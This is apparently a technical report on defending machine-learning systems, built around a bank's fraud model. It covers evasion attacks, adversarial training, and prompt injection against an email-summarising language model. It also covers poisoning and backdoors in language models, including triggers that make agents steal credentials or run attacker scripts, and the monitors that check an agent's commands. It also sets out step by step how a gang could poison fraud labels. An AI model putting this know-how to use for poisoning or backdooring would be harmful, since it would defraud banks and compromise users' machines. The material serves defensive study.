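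However, querying is harder for the gang than for a researcher, because refused payments use up its cards. Suppose the bank refuses half of the gang's trial payments and locks a card after three refusals. A search of 1,000 payments would use up about 167 cards, a third of the gang's monthly supply. Limits on repeated attempts, both on each card and across cards, make the search even harder.

An attacker can also avoid most queries to the real model by training a substitute, finding inputs that fool it, and trying those on the real model. These inputs often fool both, partly because models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. A gang with its own records of approved and refused payments could search for such inputs without the bank noticing, so a count of suspicious attempts will understate the risk.

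### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence for neural networks is to attack the model while training it. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ (theta) that solve

min over θ of E[ max over x̃ in B(x) of L(f_θ(x̃), y) ]

The expression after "min over θ of" is the worst-case error Rᵨ from the start of the report, where L is the loss and B(x) is the set of permitted changes. The engineer chooses the parameters θ that make this error as small as possible.

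Adversarial training takes a batch of examples and alters each one to increase the current model's loss, keeping the correct labels. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples and repeats with the next batch. If each attack takes ten steps, finding the alterations takes roughly ten times as much computation as adjusting the parameters, so training takes about eleven times as long as standard training.

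In the three-feature model, with a limit of 0.1 per feature, the worst-case score of a fraud is its ordinary score minus 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A model with weights (1, 0, 0) gives the earlier payment a score of only 0.20, but the attacker can lower that score by at most 0.1, so the bank still blocks the payment. However, this model ignores the account's age and the hour, so it will make more mistakes on ordinary payments if those features help identify fraud.

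Adversarial training makes known attacks fail more often, within the set of changes B(x) that the engineers chose, but it doesn't prove that the finished model is robust. For the bank, B(x) should contain the changes in the threat model, such as a lower amount or a different hour. Training against tiny changes to every feature would prepare the model for attacks the bank doesn't face.

#### Results on RobustBench

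Defences of this kind are usually compared on a public leaderboard of image models, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. It runs AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks, on every model. Its best-known test, CIFAR-10, consists of small photographs in ten classes. In the main version, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. On the leaderboard of late 2020, an undefended model correctly classified 94.78 per cent of ordinary photographs and 0.00 per cent of attacked ones. The best defended model correctly classified 65.87 per cent of attacked photographs.

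*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 defended models in four of RobustBench's tests with undefended ones. The table gives the most robust model in each test. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has a thousand, with larger photographs.

| Test and permitted change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Behind best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 5.9 points |
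| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 12.2 points |

A difference of 5.9 points means an error rate of 6.4 per cent instead of 0.5, or nearly thirteen times as many mistakes on ordinary photographs. Defence explains only part of that difference, because the best undefended models often use different designs. When Bunzel compared models of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 points on the ℓ2 test to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. This range is approximate, because about half of the comparisons used a related design when nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

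All four models in the table come from the same 2024 work, and the leaderboard has no more recent models. The results are for photographs, so the bank cannot apply the figures to payments, but it should also report both accuracies beside those of an undefended model. If adversarial training raised wrongful blocks from 1 per cent of legitimate payments to 3 per cent, the bank would block almost 3,000 legitimate payments a day and exceed its own limit of 1.5 per cent, however well the model resisted the gang.

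### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing offers a proof. Instead of classifying an input once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, then no change smaller than a certain ℓ2 distance can alter the result. That distance is the certified radius:

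R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula follows from geometry. The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and the cloud moves when an attacker moves the input. Ninety per cent of the cloud lies in the region where the model gives the winning answer. The attacker's best case is a straight border 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre, with a single rival answer on the other side. The attacker must move the centre to that border to reduce the winning answer's share to half. Any other arrangement requires a move at least as large. The argument doesn't depend on the model's internal workings,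 so it applies to a network of any size.

The system has to estimate p from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound for p is about 0.884, and the radius shrinks to about 0.60. Even if all 1,000 agreed, the bound would be 0.997 and the radius about 1.37. More noise would extend the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, so accuracy falls. One remedy that Vassilev and colleagues mention is to clean each noisy copy with a separate denoising model before classifying it.

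The certificate guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same within the certified radius, and a wrong answer can be certified as easily as a right one. Each certificate applies to one input, and typically only some inputs in a test receive a useful radius. The radius is measured in ℓ2 distance. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so changing every one by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, which is larger than any of the radii above. A smoothed model with a certificate and a RobustBench model with 75 per cent accuracy under attack have therefore passed different tests.

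Smoothing is a poor fit for the bank. Running the model on 1,000 noisy copies of each of the bank's 100,000 daily payments would take 100 million runs a day. Adding noise also makes sense for an amount but not for a country or a type of merchant. Finally, a gang that cuts a payment from €500 to €50 makes a far larger change than most certificates cover.

Formal methods avoid sampling but are slow, and a bank with a small model may not need them. For a linear score, the worst case is the one-line sum above, which engineers can calculate exactly for every payment in the test set using only the features a fraudster can change.

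### Adversarial training when the data changes

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that training a model to resist attacks can make it either better or worse at coping with ordinary changes in its data. Earlier researchers had reported a trade-off, in which this adversarial training made models rely more on shortcuts and so do worse when the shortcuts stopped working.

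They studied linear models with two features. One, the core feature, always reflects the correct answer, while the other is a shortcut that agrees with it only some of the time. For the bank, the core feature might be a customer's usual spending pattern and the shortcut the hour of the night. The accuracy of such a model on one group of payments is

Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

with a plus sign for payments where the shortcut agrees with the truth and a minus sign where it misleads. Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability, m₁ and m₂ measure how easily each feature separates fraud from honest payments, and τ (tau) is the weight on the shortcut relative to the core feature.

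Let m₁ and m₂ both equal 1, and suppose the shortcut holds for 95 per cent of past payments. A model with τ = 1 then gets 90.0 per cent of those payments right, and a model with τ = 0.5 gets 89.8 per cent, so they score almost the same on an ordinary test. If the shortcut later holds only half the time, accuracy falls to 71 per cent for the first model and 79 per cent for the second. It therefore matters whether training on attacked data raises or lowers τ.

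Wang and colleagues trained a model on clean data, used it to alter that data, trained a second model on the result, and tested it on a balanced mix. When the shortcut was only moderately common, ℓ∞ alterations reduced the second model's reliance on it across a wide range of conditions. When the training data was heavily skewed, the alterations reduced that reliance if the core feature was easier to learn than the shortcut, but could increase it if the shortcut was easier. Standard adversarial training, in which the alterations change at every step, gave results consistent with these.

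All the data was synthetic and built to match the theory, so the experiments are better evidence for the mathematics than for how a large network will behave. They do undermine any general claim that adversarial training helps or harms when conditions change. The bank can easily check the effect on its own model by training one version with adversarial training and one without, then comparing them on payments from months that neither has seen.

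### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Suppose an engineer tries to protect the three-feature model by rounding every feature to the nearest 0.1 before scoring. A small change to a feature now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient has no direction to follow, so it fails. But the weakness is still there, because the payment (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) still scores −0.05 and goes through.

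Many published defences relied on blocking the gradient. Vassilev and colleagues recount how researchers defeated several of them by replacing the part that blocked it with a smooth approximation. Others bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and a later group broke 13 defences by designing an attack for each. On the 2020 leaderboard, two defences from leading conferences had accuracies of 0.28 and 0.26 per cent under attack, hardly better than no defence. Later work showed that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly.

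These failures came from testing a new defence against old attacks. An adaptive evaluation gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and lets them switch methods when one fails. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers know the design, because a design used in many places will not stay secret. The test is also fair, because the bank should know before paying for a defence if it works only while nobody knows about it.

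RobustBench addresses this problem partly by accepting only models that generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust, though the maintainers acknowledge that some, including randomised smoothing, come with proofs of robustness. They also invite outsiders to attack the listed models with other methods, because a defence could become tuned to AutoAttack, as earlier ones were tuned to weaker tests.

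The bank can apply the same idea on a small scale. People who did not build the defence should attack it, with access to its source code and a budget fixed in advance. They should begin with the simple tricks that criminals use, then try whatever the defence seems least able to stop. They should report the best attack they found, the effort it took, and the defence's accuracy on ordinary payments. An average over all attempted attacks is misleading, because a gang will use the one that works.

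### Prompt injection

Language models can also be attacked through the text they read. Suppose the bank uses one to summarise customers' emails about disputed payments. A fraudster could send an email with a passage telling the model to describe the claim as genuine. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in text it reads, against the wishes of its user or operator. The user is often the victim of prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get around the limits set by the model's developer.

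Language models are vulnerable to instructions hidden in their input because they don't reliably separate commands from data. Conventional software can keep the two apart, so a customer whose surname happens to be a command causes no harm in a well-built database. A language model that summarises customer emails for a bank receives the bank's instructions and the email as one stream of text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat the email only as material to summarise. Developers can mark the untrusted text, train the model to give it less authority, or use another model to look for suspicious passages. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but none of them fully separates instructions from data.

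Randomised smoothing provides a certificate of robustness, but no comparable certificate covers arbitrary text written by an attacker. The smoothing proof needs a distance within which the correct answer stays the same. Text has no natural distance of this kind, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while rewriting a whole paragraph may preserve it. An attacker who writes an email for a model to summarise is also not limited to small changes. Finally, the proof applies to a choice among fixed answers, whereas a summary should change when the email does.

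*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* presents SmoothLLM as a defence against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM adapts randomized smoothing, without the full guarantee, by running the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combining the results. This multiplies the computation required and may lower the quality of the answers. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will bring out that behaviour. The result does not show that an attacker can find the prompt easily, so making the behaviour rarer is still useful.

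Tests of these defences have repeated the earlier mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 participants, and succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, but more than 95 per cent of the adapted attacks.

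The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A petty fraudster may give up much sooner. The defences also faced different tests, so their attack success rates can't be used to rank them. Newer models may resist attacks better than those of 2025, but a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks would not show this.

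Developers often give such rates in a system card, the document released with a model. A rate is useful to the bank only if the developer also reports the test conditions: whether the attackers could adapt, how many attempts they had, which tools the model could use, and whether the test used the same safeguards that customers get. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the bank accepts email from anyone, there is no obvious limit on attempts.

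### Limiting what a deceived system can do

No defence stops every injection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce malicious output. The bank would then consider what the worst possible output could lead to, and remove the permissions that would allow unacceptable harm.

The model that reads customers' emails does not need to release payments, change the fraud threshold or open other customers' records. If it must pass information to another program, it can choose a category from a short list, such as "card stolen", "goods not delivered" or "other", and ordinary software can reject any other output. A second model, with access to accounts, might act on the category without seeing the email. An attacker can still make the first model choose the wrong category, but can no longer send arbitrary instructions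 to the part of the system that moves money.

Hard limits also make the worst-case loss predictable. Suppose the bank wants small refunds to be automatic. If ordinary software caps them at €50 each and €1,000 a day in total, the bank can lose at most €1,000 a day through these refunds, whatever an attacker writes, provided that the model cannot alter that software. The drawback is that honest customers with larger claims must wait for a person to review them.

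Limiting the model's permissions does not protect the analyst who reads its summary. An attack could cause the model to leave out the one detail that shows a claim to be false, and the analyst, who has the authority to act, would then make the wrong decision. Showing the original email beside the summary helps if the analyst has time to read it.

The same approach works for the fraud model, and may help more than another round of adversarial training. The bank can cap spending on new accounts, delay large transfers for a few hours, or ask the customer to confirm an unusual purchase through the banking app. If a gang found a combination of amount and hour that the model passes, these measures would still limit how much it could steal before somebody noticed.

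## Defending against tampered training data and model components

Poisoning corrupts what goes into building a model, whereas the attacks described so far target a finished one. A gang that can influence what the bank's model learns can teach it to pass the payments the gang wants, rather than having to search for payments the model misses.

### Three kinds of poisoning

Some poisoning lowers a model's overall performance. If an attacker relabelled a large share of the bank's payments at random, the model would catch fewer frauds of every type. Vassilev and colleagues note that the damage is usually large enough to show up in ordinary performance figures.

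The damage also depends on the share of bad records. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which a share ε was corrupted. They measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts clean text. The results roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where C and a varied with the model's size and the length of training. In a simple, smooth model of learning, a would be 2. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and because the clean model already sits at the lowest point of its loss, the loss rises only with the square of that movement. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and the team's tentative explanation is that rare examples carry much of what a model learns. In either case, adding clean data dilutes the harm.

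Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only on cases the attacker has chosen. Suppose the bank's records for the past year contain 40 purchases of gift cards for €180 to €200 between 2 and 3 a.m., of which 12 were fraudulent. The model estimates a 30 per cent chance of fraud for such a purchase and blocks it, because the bank's threshold is 5 per cent. A gang then opens 12 accounts under stolen identities, makes 25 of these purchases from each, and confirms every one as genuine when the bank's app asks. The bank now holds 300 false "legitimate" labels, and the share of recorded fraud in the pattern falls to

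12 / (40 + 300) ≈ 3.5 per cent

After the next retraining, the model passes these purchases, and the gang can start making them with stolen cards. A real model would also learn from similar payments, so the gang might need more than 300 labels, but 300 is less than 0.001 per cent of the year's 36.5 million payments.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first one to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. A later team used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. If the bank's model read the reference text on a payment, the gang could plant an odd phrase as a trigger and attach it to any fraud, not just gift cards bought at night.

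An attacker may also alter the model itself. This matters to a bank that downloads a language model, because the bank does not see the training data or know who handled it.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A test can't reveal a backdoor unless some of its cases contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows. The gift-card attack is nearly as hard to detect. The bank records 73,000 frauds a year, so missing all 12 in the pattern would lower the catch rate by less than 0.02 percentage points, far below the 0.4-point uncertainty of a test on 10,000 frauds. The test payments also come from the same records as the training data, and some carry the gang's false labels, so approving them counts as correct.

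In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built language models that could run commands on a user's computer, and trained them to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. The poisoned models did so on at least 99.6 per cent of requests with that date. The 8-billion-parameter models averaged within 0.6 points of the original model on 18 standard benchmarks. The smaller models lost about six points, which a buyer could easily blame on the extra training. The developer's training figures may not reveal the backdoor either. Four runs on the same mix of data finished with almost identical loss, yet the backdoor worked 23 per cent of the time in one and 99.7 per cent in another.

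### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

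The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team trained 72 models in total, repeating each set-up three times and including extra runs with half or double the clean text for the two smaller model sizes.

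The team measured the attack's success by giving each model 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the text it wrote next. An increase above 50 meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, when the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

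The three document counts tested only place the threshold between 100 and 250, but the point in training when the gibberish emerged gives a closer estimate. Anthropic's charts show it emerging after the smallest model had trained on roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents and the two largest on about 100 to 125, so the larger models needed, if anything, fewer.

The team found the same pattern when it trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the German backdoor work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number needed did depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. With a dataset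 of 1,000 examples, the number rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate to a sixteenth.

A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the poisoned documents. In the gift-card attack, however, genuine frauds in the same pattern do contradict the false labels. If the bank had recorded 120 frauds among 400 such purchases, the gang would have needed more than 2,000 false labels instead of 200. But adding millions of unrelated records doesn't help the defender in either case.

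Gibberish is only a nuisance, and Anthropic acknowledges that the result may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Anthropic also argues that getting any page into a training set is harder for attackers than producing enough pages.

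### Harmful behaviour and later training

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested backdoors that cause harmful actions. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 fine-tuning experiments in which they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Models never learned the credential-stealing backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and usually did from about 1,000. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which supports the 2025 finding, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The share did affect how well the backdoor was hidden, since most backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

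Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the web text used for the first stage of training. Their documents stated, in ordinary prose such as a note about a software fix, that a certain kind of file path calls for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They then gave the models three rounds of clean training. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of prompts containing such a path, but never issued it on ordinary test prompts.

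That 0.1 per cent amounts to about 500,000 documents, not 250. In single runs that used a rare string of characters as the trigger instead, the attack succeeded on 20 per cent of prompts at that level, but on only 1.4 per cent with 2,500 documents. Because the experiment kept the total amount of text fixed, it cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text made the difference. It does suggest that making a model reliably take a harmful action requires far more poisoned data than making it produce gibberish.

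The success of a poisoning attack also depends on which examples the attacker chooses. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports success rates from 3 to 80 per cent for the same number of poisoned examples, depending on which ones were used. A developer who tests only randomly chosen poisoned examples could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

Evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that 100 corrective examples reduced the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training nearly eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. But the backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues was as strong after all three rounds as after the first. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence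 (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three of four kinds of backdoor survived, but the fourth, which bypassed safety limits, mostly did not.

These results would make sense if later training removes behaviour that it directly contradicts. Safety training contains many refusals of harmful requests, but probably no examples of what to do with a particular file path. A developer therefore can't count on safety training to remove a behaviour nobody has thought of.

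### Controlling sources and fixing versions

The earliest defence is to decide whose data to accept. The bank would record whether each label came from a customer, a dispute or an analyst, and limit how much any one source can contribute. If it counted at most five confirmations per account for similar purchases, the gang's 12 accounts could add only 60 false labels. Fraud would then make up 12 per cent of the pattern, and the model would still block those purchases. The gang would need 41 accounts to avoid the block.

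Accepting data only from trusted sources helps keep out strangers' tampering, but it doesn't stop a bribed analyst or detect that an attacker has altered a trusted source. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Developers of large language models also can't vet every page they use.

Once the bank accepts a dataset or model, it should store a fixed copy and compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Checking the hash before each use catches later substitutions. This is especially important for datasets that consist of a list of web addresses, because the pages can change after the compilers check them. An attacker can exploit this by buying expired domains on the list. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M,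 a large image collection, this way at about $60.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released. If the publisher is the attacker, as Pallakonda and colleagues assume, the poisoned model would pass the check.

### Screening unusual records

Poisoned records often differ from the rest, so engineers can look for outliers. They can also group records by how the model represents them internally and inspect any unusual cluster. An older method adds records one at a time and rejects any that lower accuracy. It can catch crude mislabelling but can miss backdoor records, which need not lower accuracy.

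Vassilev and colleagues report that screening works better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data and less well against stealthy attacks. Some attackers alter only the examples and leave the labels correct, which usually takes more records but gives a reviewer no false label to find. Researchers have shown that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, 2026) describes a language model that learned a planted secret that never appeared in its training text, so searching the text for the secret would have found nothing.

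The small numbers also make filtering difficult. If an attacker places 25,000 documents and a filter removes 99 per cent, 250 remain. The gang's gift-card purchases would probably pass a check of individual payments, since each looks like something a custommight buy. A check of each account's purchases is more likely to catch them, because few customers make 25 nearly identical purchases in the middle of the night.

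### Robust training

Engineers can also change the training method so that a few bad records have less influence. One option is to ignore the records with the highest loss, which tend to include mislabeled records but also rare cases of real fraud. Another is to split the data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. Each poisoned record then affects only one vote, so the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same if there are too few poisoned records to overturn the winning margin.

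Suppose 50 models vote on a gift-card purchase and, without poisoning, 41 would call it fraud and 9 legitimate. Each corrupted model can switch one vote from fraud to legitimate, so 15 corrupted models leave a majority of 26 to 24, while 16 produce a tie. If the bank assigns payments to parts at random, the gang's 300 false labels can easily reach all 50 models, and the guarantee gives no protection. If it assigns whole accounts instead, 12 accounts can corrupt at most 12 models, and the purchase stays blocked. The assignment must follow a fixed rule that does not depend on the other records.

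The guarantee fails if the gang opens more accounts, and it covers only payments on which the clean models would have agreed by a wide margin. Each model is also trained on only a fiftieth of the data, so the models together may miss frauds that a single model trained on all of it would catch.

### Testing behaviour after training

Some tests try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a small change that makes the model give the same answer for many different inputs. They suit fixed patterns such as a patch on an image. Vassilev and colleagues warn that most of these defences were designed for image models, and that triggers based on meaning, or ones that change with the input, are harder to find. For the fraud model, a simpler test is to collect recent frauds that analysts have independently confirmed and compare the model's catch rates by merchant type, amount and hour. If the model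 normally catches 80 per cent of frauds but misses all 20 confirmed gift-card frauds, chance is not a credible explanation. The test will miss a trigger that depends on a combination the engineers did not think to check separately.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that checks each command a language model issues before the command runs. A small classifier flags dangerous commands, and a second language model then judges whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands were the same upload to the same address, so the result does not show how well the monitor would catch others. Hu and colleagues also favour checking actions, because the attacker's command has to run whatever the trigger was.

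### Recovering from a poisoned dataset

Suppose analysts notice a rise in disputed gift-card purchases. The bank's records now contain 328 "legitimate" labels for the pattern, of which only 28 are correct. If each label carries its source, account and date, a search shows that 300 came from confirmations by the same 12 accounts. The bank can check those accounts, remove all their labels, including those for other kinds of purchase, and retrain the model. Removing the labels returns the recorded share of fraud in the pattern to 30 per cent.

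Without those records, the bank would have to investigate all 328 payments or delete every "legitimate" label in the pattern. Deleting the labels would leave 12 frauds and no honest purchases, so the model would probably flag too many honest customers who buy gift cards at night. Researchers have developed methods that trace a bad decision back to the training records that led to it, which may help when sources are missing.

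The bank should retrain from scratch on the cleaned data rather than continue training the poisoned model, because Souly and colleagues found that further clean training often weakened a backdoor only slowly. If the bank can't identify every bad record, it can go back to a stored copy of the data from before the gang opened its accounts, and add later records only after checking their sources. This removes the poison if the copy is older than the attack, but the bank loses some recent examples of fraud. The gang could still try again with new accounts, so the bank also needs the limit on confirmations.

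If another company trained the language model, the bank has no training data to clean. It can switch to a different model or withdraw the current model's access to accounts and payments until the supplier has replaced it.

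## Designing for user and operator error

Like poisoning, an honest mistake can ruin part of a model's data while barely affecting its overall results. Suppose the bank's fraud model expects amounts in cents, and a group of electronics merchants updates its software so that it sends amounts in euros. A €450 purchase arrives as 450, which the model treats as €4.50. Customers still pay the right price, because the fault affects only the copy of the amount that goes to the model. But purchases on stolen cards now look trivial, and the catch rate for these merchants falls from 80 per cent to 10. If they carry 2 per cent of the bank's frauds, the overall catch rate becomes

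0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 10% = 78.6%

Only four of the 200 daily frauds involve these merchants, so the bank catches about 157 frauds a day instead of 160. This is about 79 per cent, still above the bank's threshold of 75 per cent. Nobody would notice the drop, because the daily figure normally varies by five or six in either direction. Complaints would give no warning either, because honest purchases also look smaller and the model probably blocks fewer of them. At €120 per missed fraud, the fault costs an extra €336 a day. Measuring the catch rate for these merchants separately would reveal the fault, but only after customers had disputed the missed payments, which can take weeks.

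### Kinds of error

User errors, whether unintended actions or wrong assumptions, can come from people who never see the model, such as the engineers who changed the merchants' software.

| Error | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Slip in entering data | An analyst types €5,000 instead of €500 |
| Vague or incomplete request | An analyst asks a language model whether a disputed payment "looks fine" without supplying the customer's history |
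| Use outside the operating domain | A team sends instant transfers to a model built for card payments |
| Misconfiguration | An engineer copies a test system's threshold into the live system |
| Over-reliance on outputs | An analyst closes an account because the model blocked one payment |
| Neglect of outputs | An analyst dismisses alerts unread because most are false |

A misconfiguration affects every payment until someone corrects it, while a slip usually affects only one. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that they had misconfigured tests of their own AI systems. Both companies know their models far better than most deployers do, so expertise alone is not enough to prevent operator errors.

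Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Measures to reduce this bias can lead to neglect, since an analyst who learns to distrust alerts may also dismiss correct ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found over-reliance and related biases in 10 of 57 studies. It also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts, or whose trust collapsed after seeing the system make a mistake, even when it was performing within the expected range. The bank should expect some neglect too, because its analysts see about six false alarms for every real fraud.

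### When user error is a design fault

The merchants' engineers made the change, but the bank had built an interface that accepted a number without a unit. If the interface had required a currency and unit with every amount, the same change would have produced an error message on the first payment. The bank needs to make that correction only once, whereas training would have to reach engineers at every merchant and would still fail if one of them forgot.

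Comparing people who do the same task can help distinguish a design fault from an individual lapse. If one analyst in 40 misreads the fraud score, that analyst probably needs help, but if 15 in 40 misread it in the same way, the bank should change the screen. The comparison isn't conclusive, because all 15 might have missed the same training session. The bank can test a new screen on a few of them before paying for a full redesign or more training.

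However, one can argue that good design does not replace competence. An analyst who closes a customer's account should check the payment record first, whatever the screen shows. Designers can't foresee every use of a tool, and if they treat every mistake as their own fault, they may restrict the tool until it is barely useful. Informing users can also take little effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment in which 175 students classified invented tissue samples, reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias.

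*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an ultrasound experiment in which twenty operators scanned the same five patients. The AI system's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator, but this range is a rough guide at best, since with five patients 40 per cent means two correct answers. The choice of view, the focus and the pressure on the probe all affect the image the system receives. Some operators clearly produced better images than others, which is an argument for training. It is also an argument for having the system check image quality and prompt the operator to scan again, which would help operators who had forgotten their training.

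The bank needs both approaches, but it should first design out the errors it can predict, so that training can focus on decisions that require judgement.

### The public and medical chatbots

Incomplete requests and misread answers both matter in medicine, where many people now ask chatbots about their symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led study, tested whether asking a chatbot helps. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

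The team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group did about as well at choosing an action and better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high, which is roughly the difference between succeeding in 34 and 48 per cent of cases.

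The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, so much of the drop from 94.9 per cent happened before people chose their answers. The rest happened when people left correct suggestions out of their answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that people listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, which is hardly better than a random pick from the suggestions.

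Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

It would be unfair to call all of this user error, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. That is why doctors ask questions. People with some medical knowledge may get more from the same kind of tool. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases, against 32.4 per cent for those without one. The cases and scoring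 differed from Bean's, so training can't account for the whole contrast, but the result is evidence that people don't always waste a model's advice.

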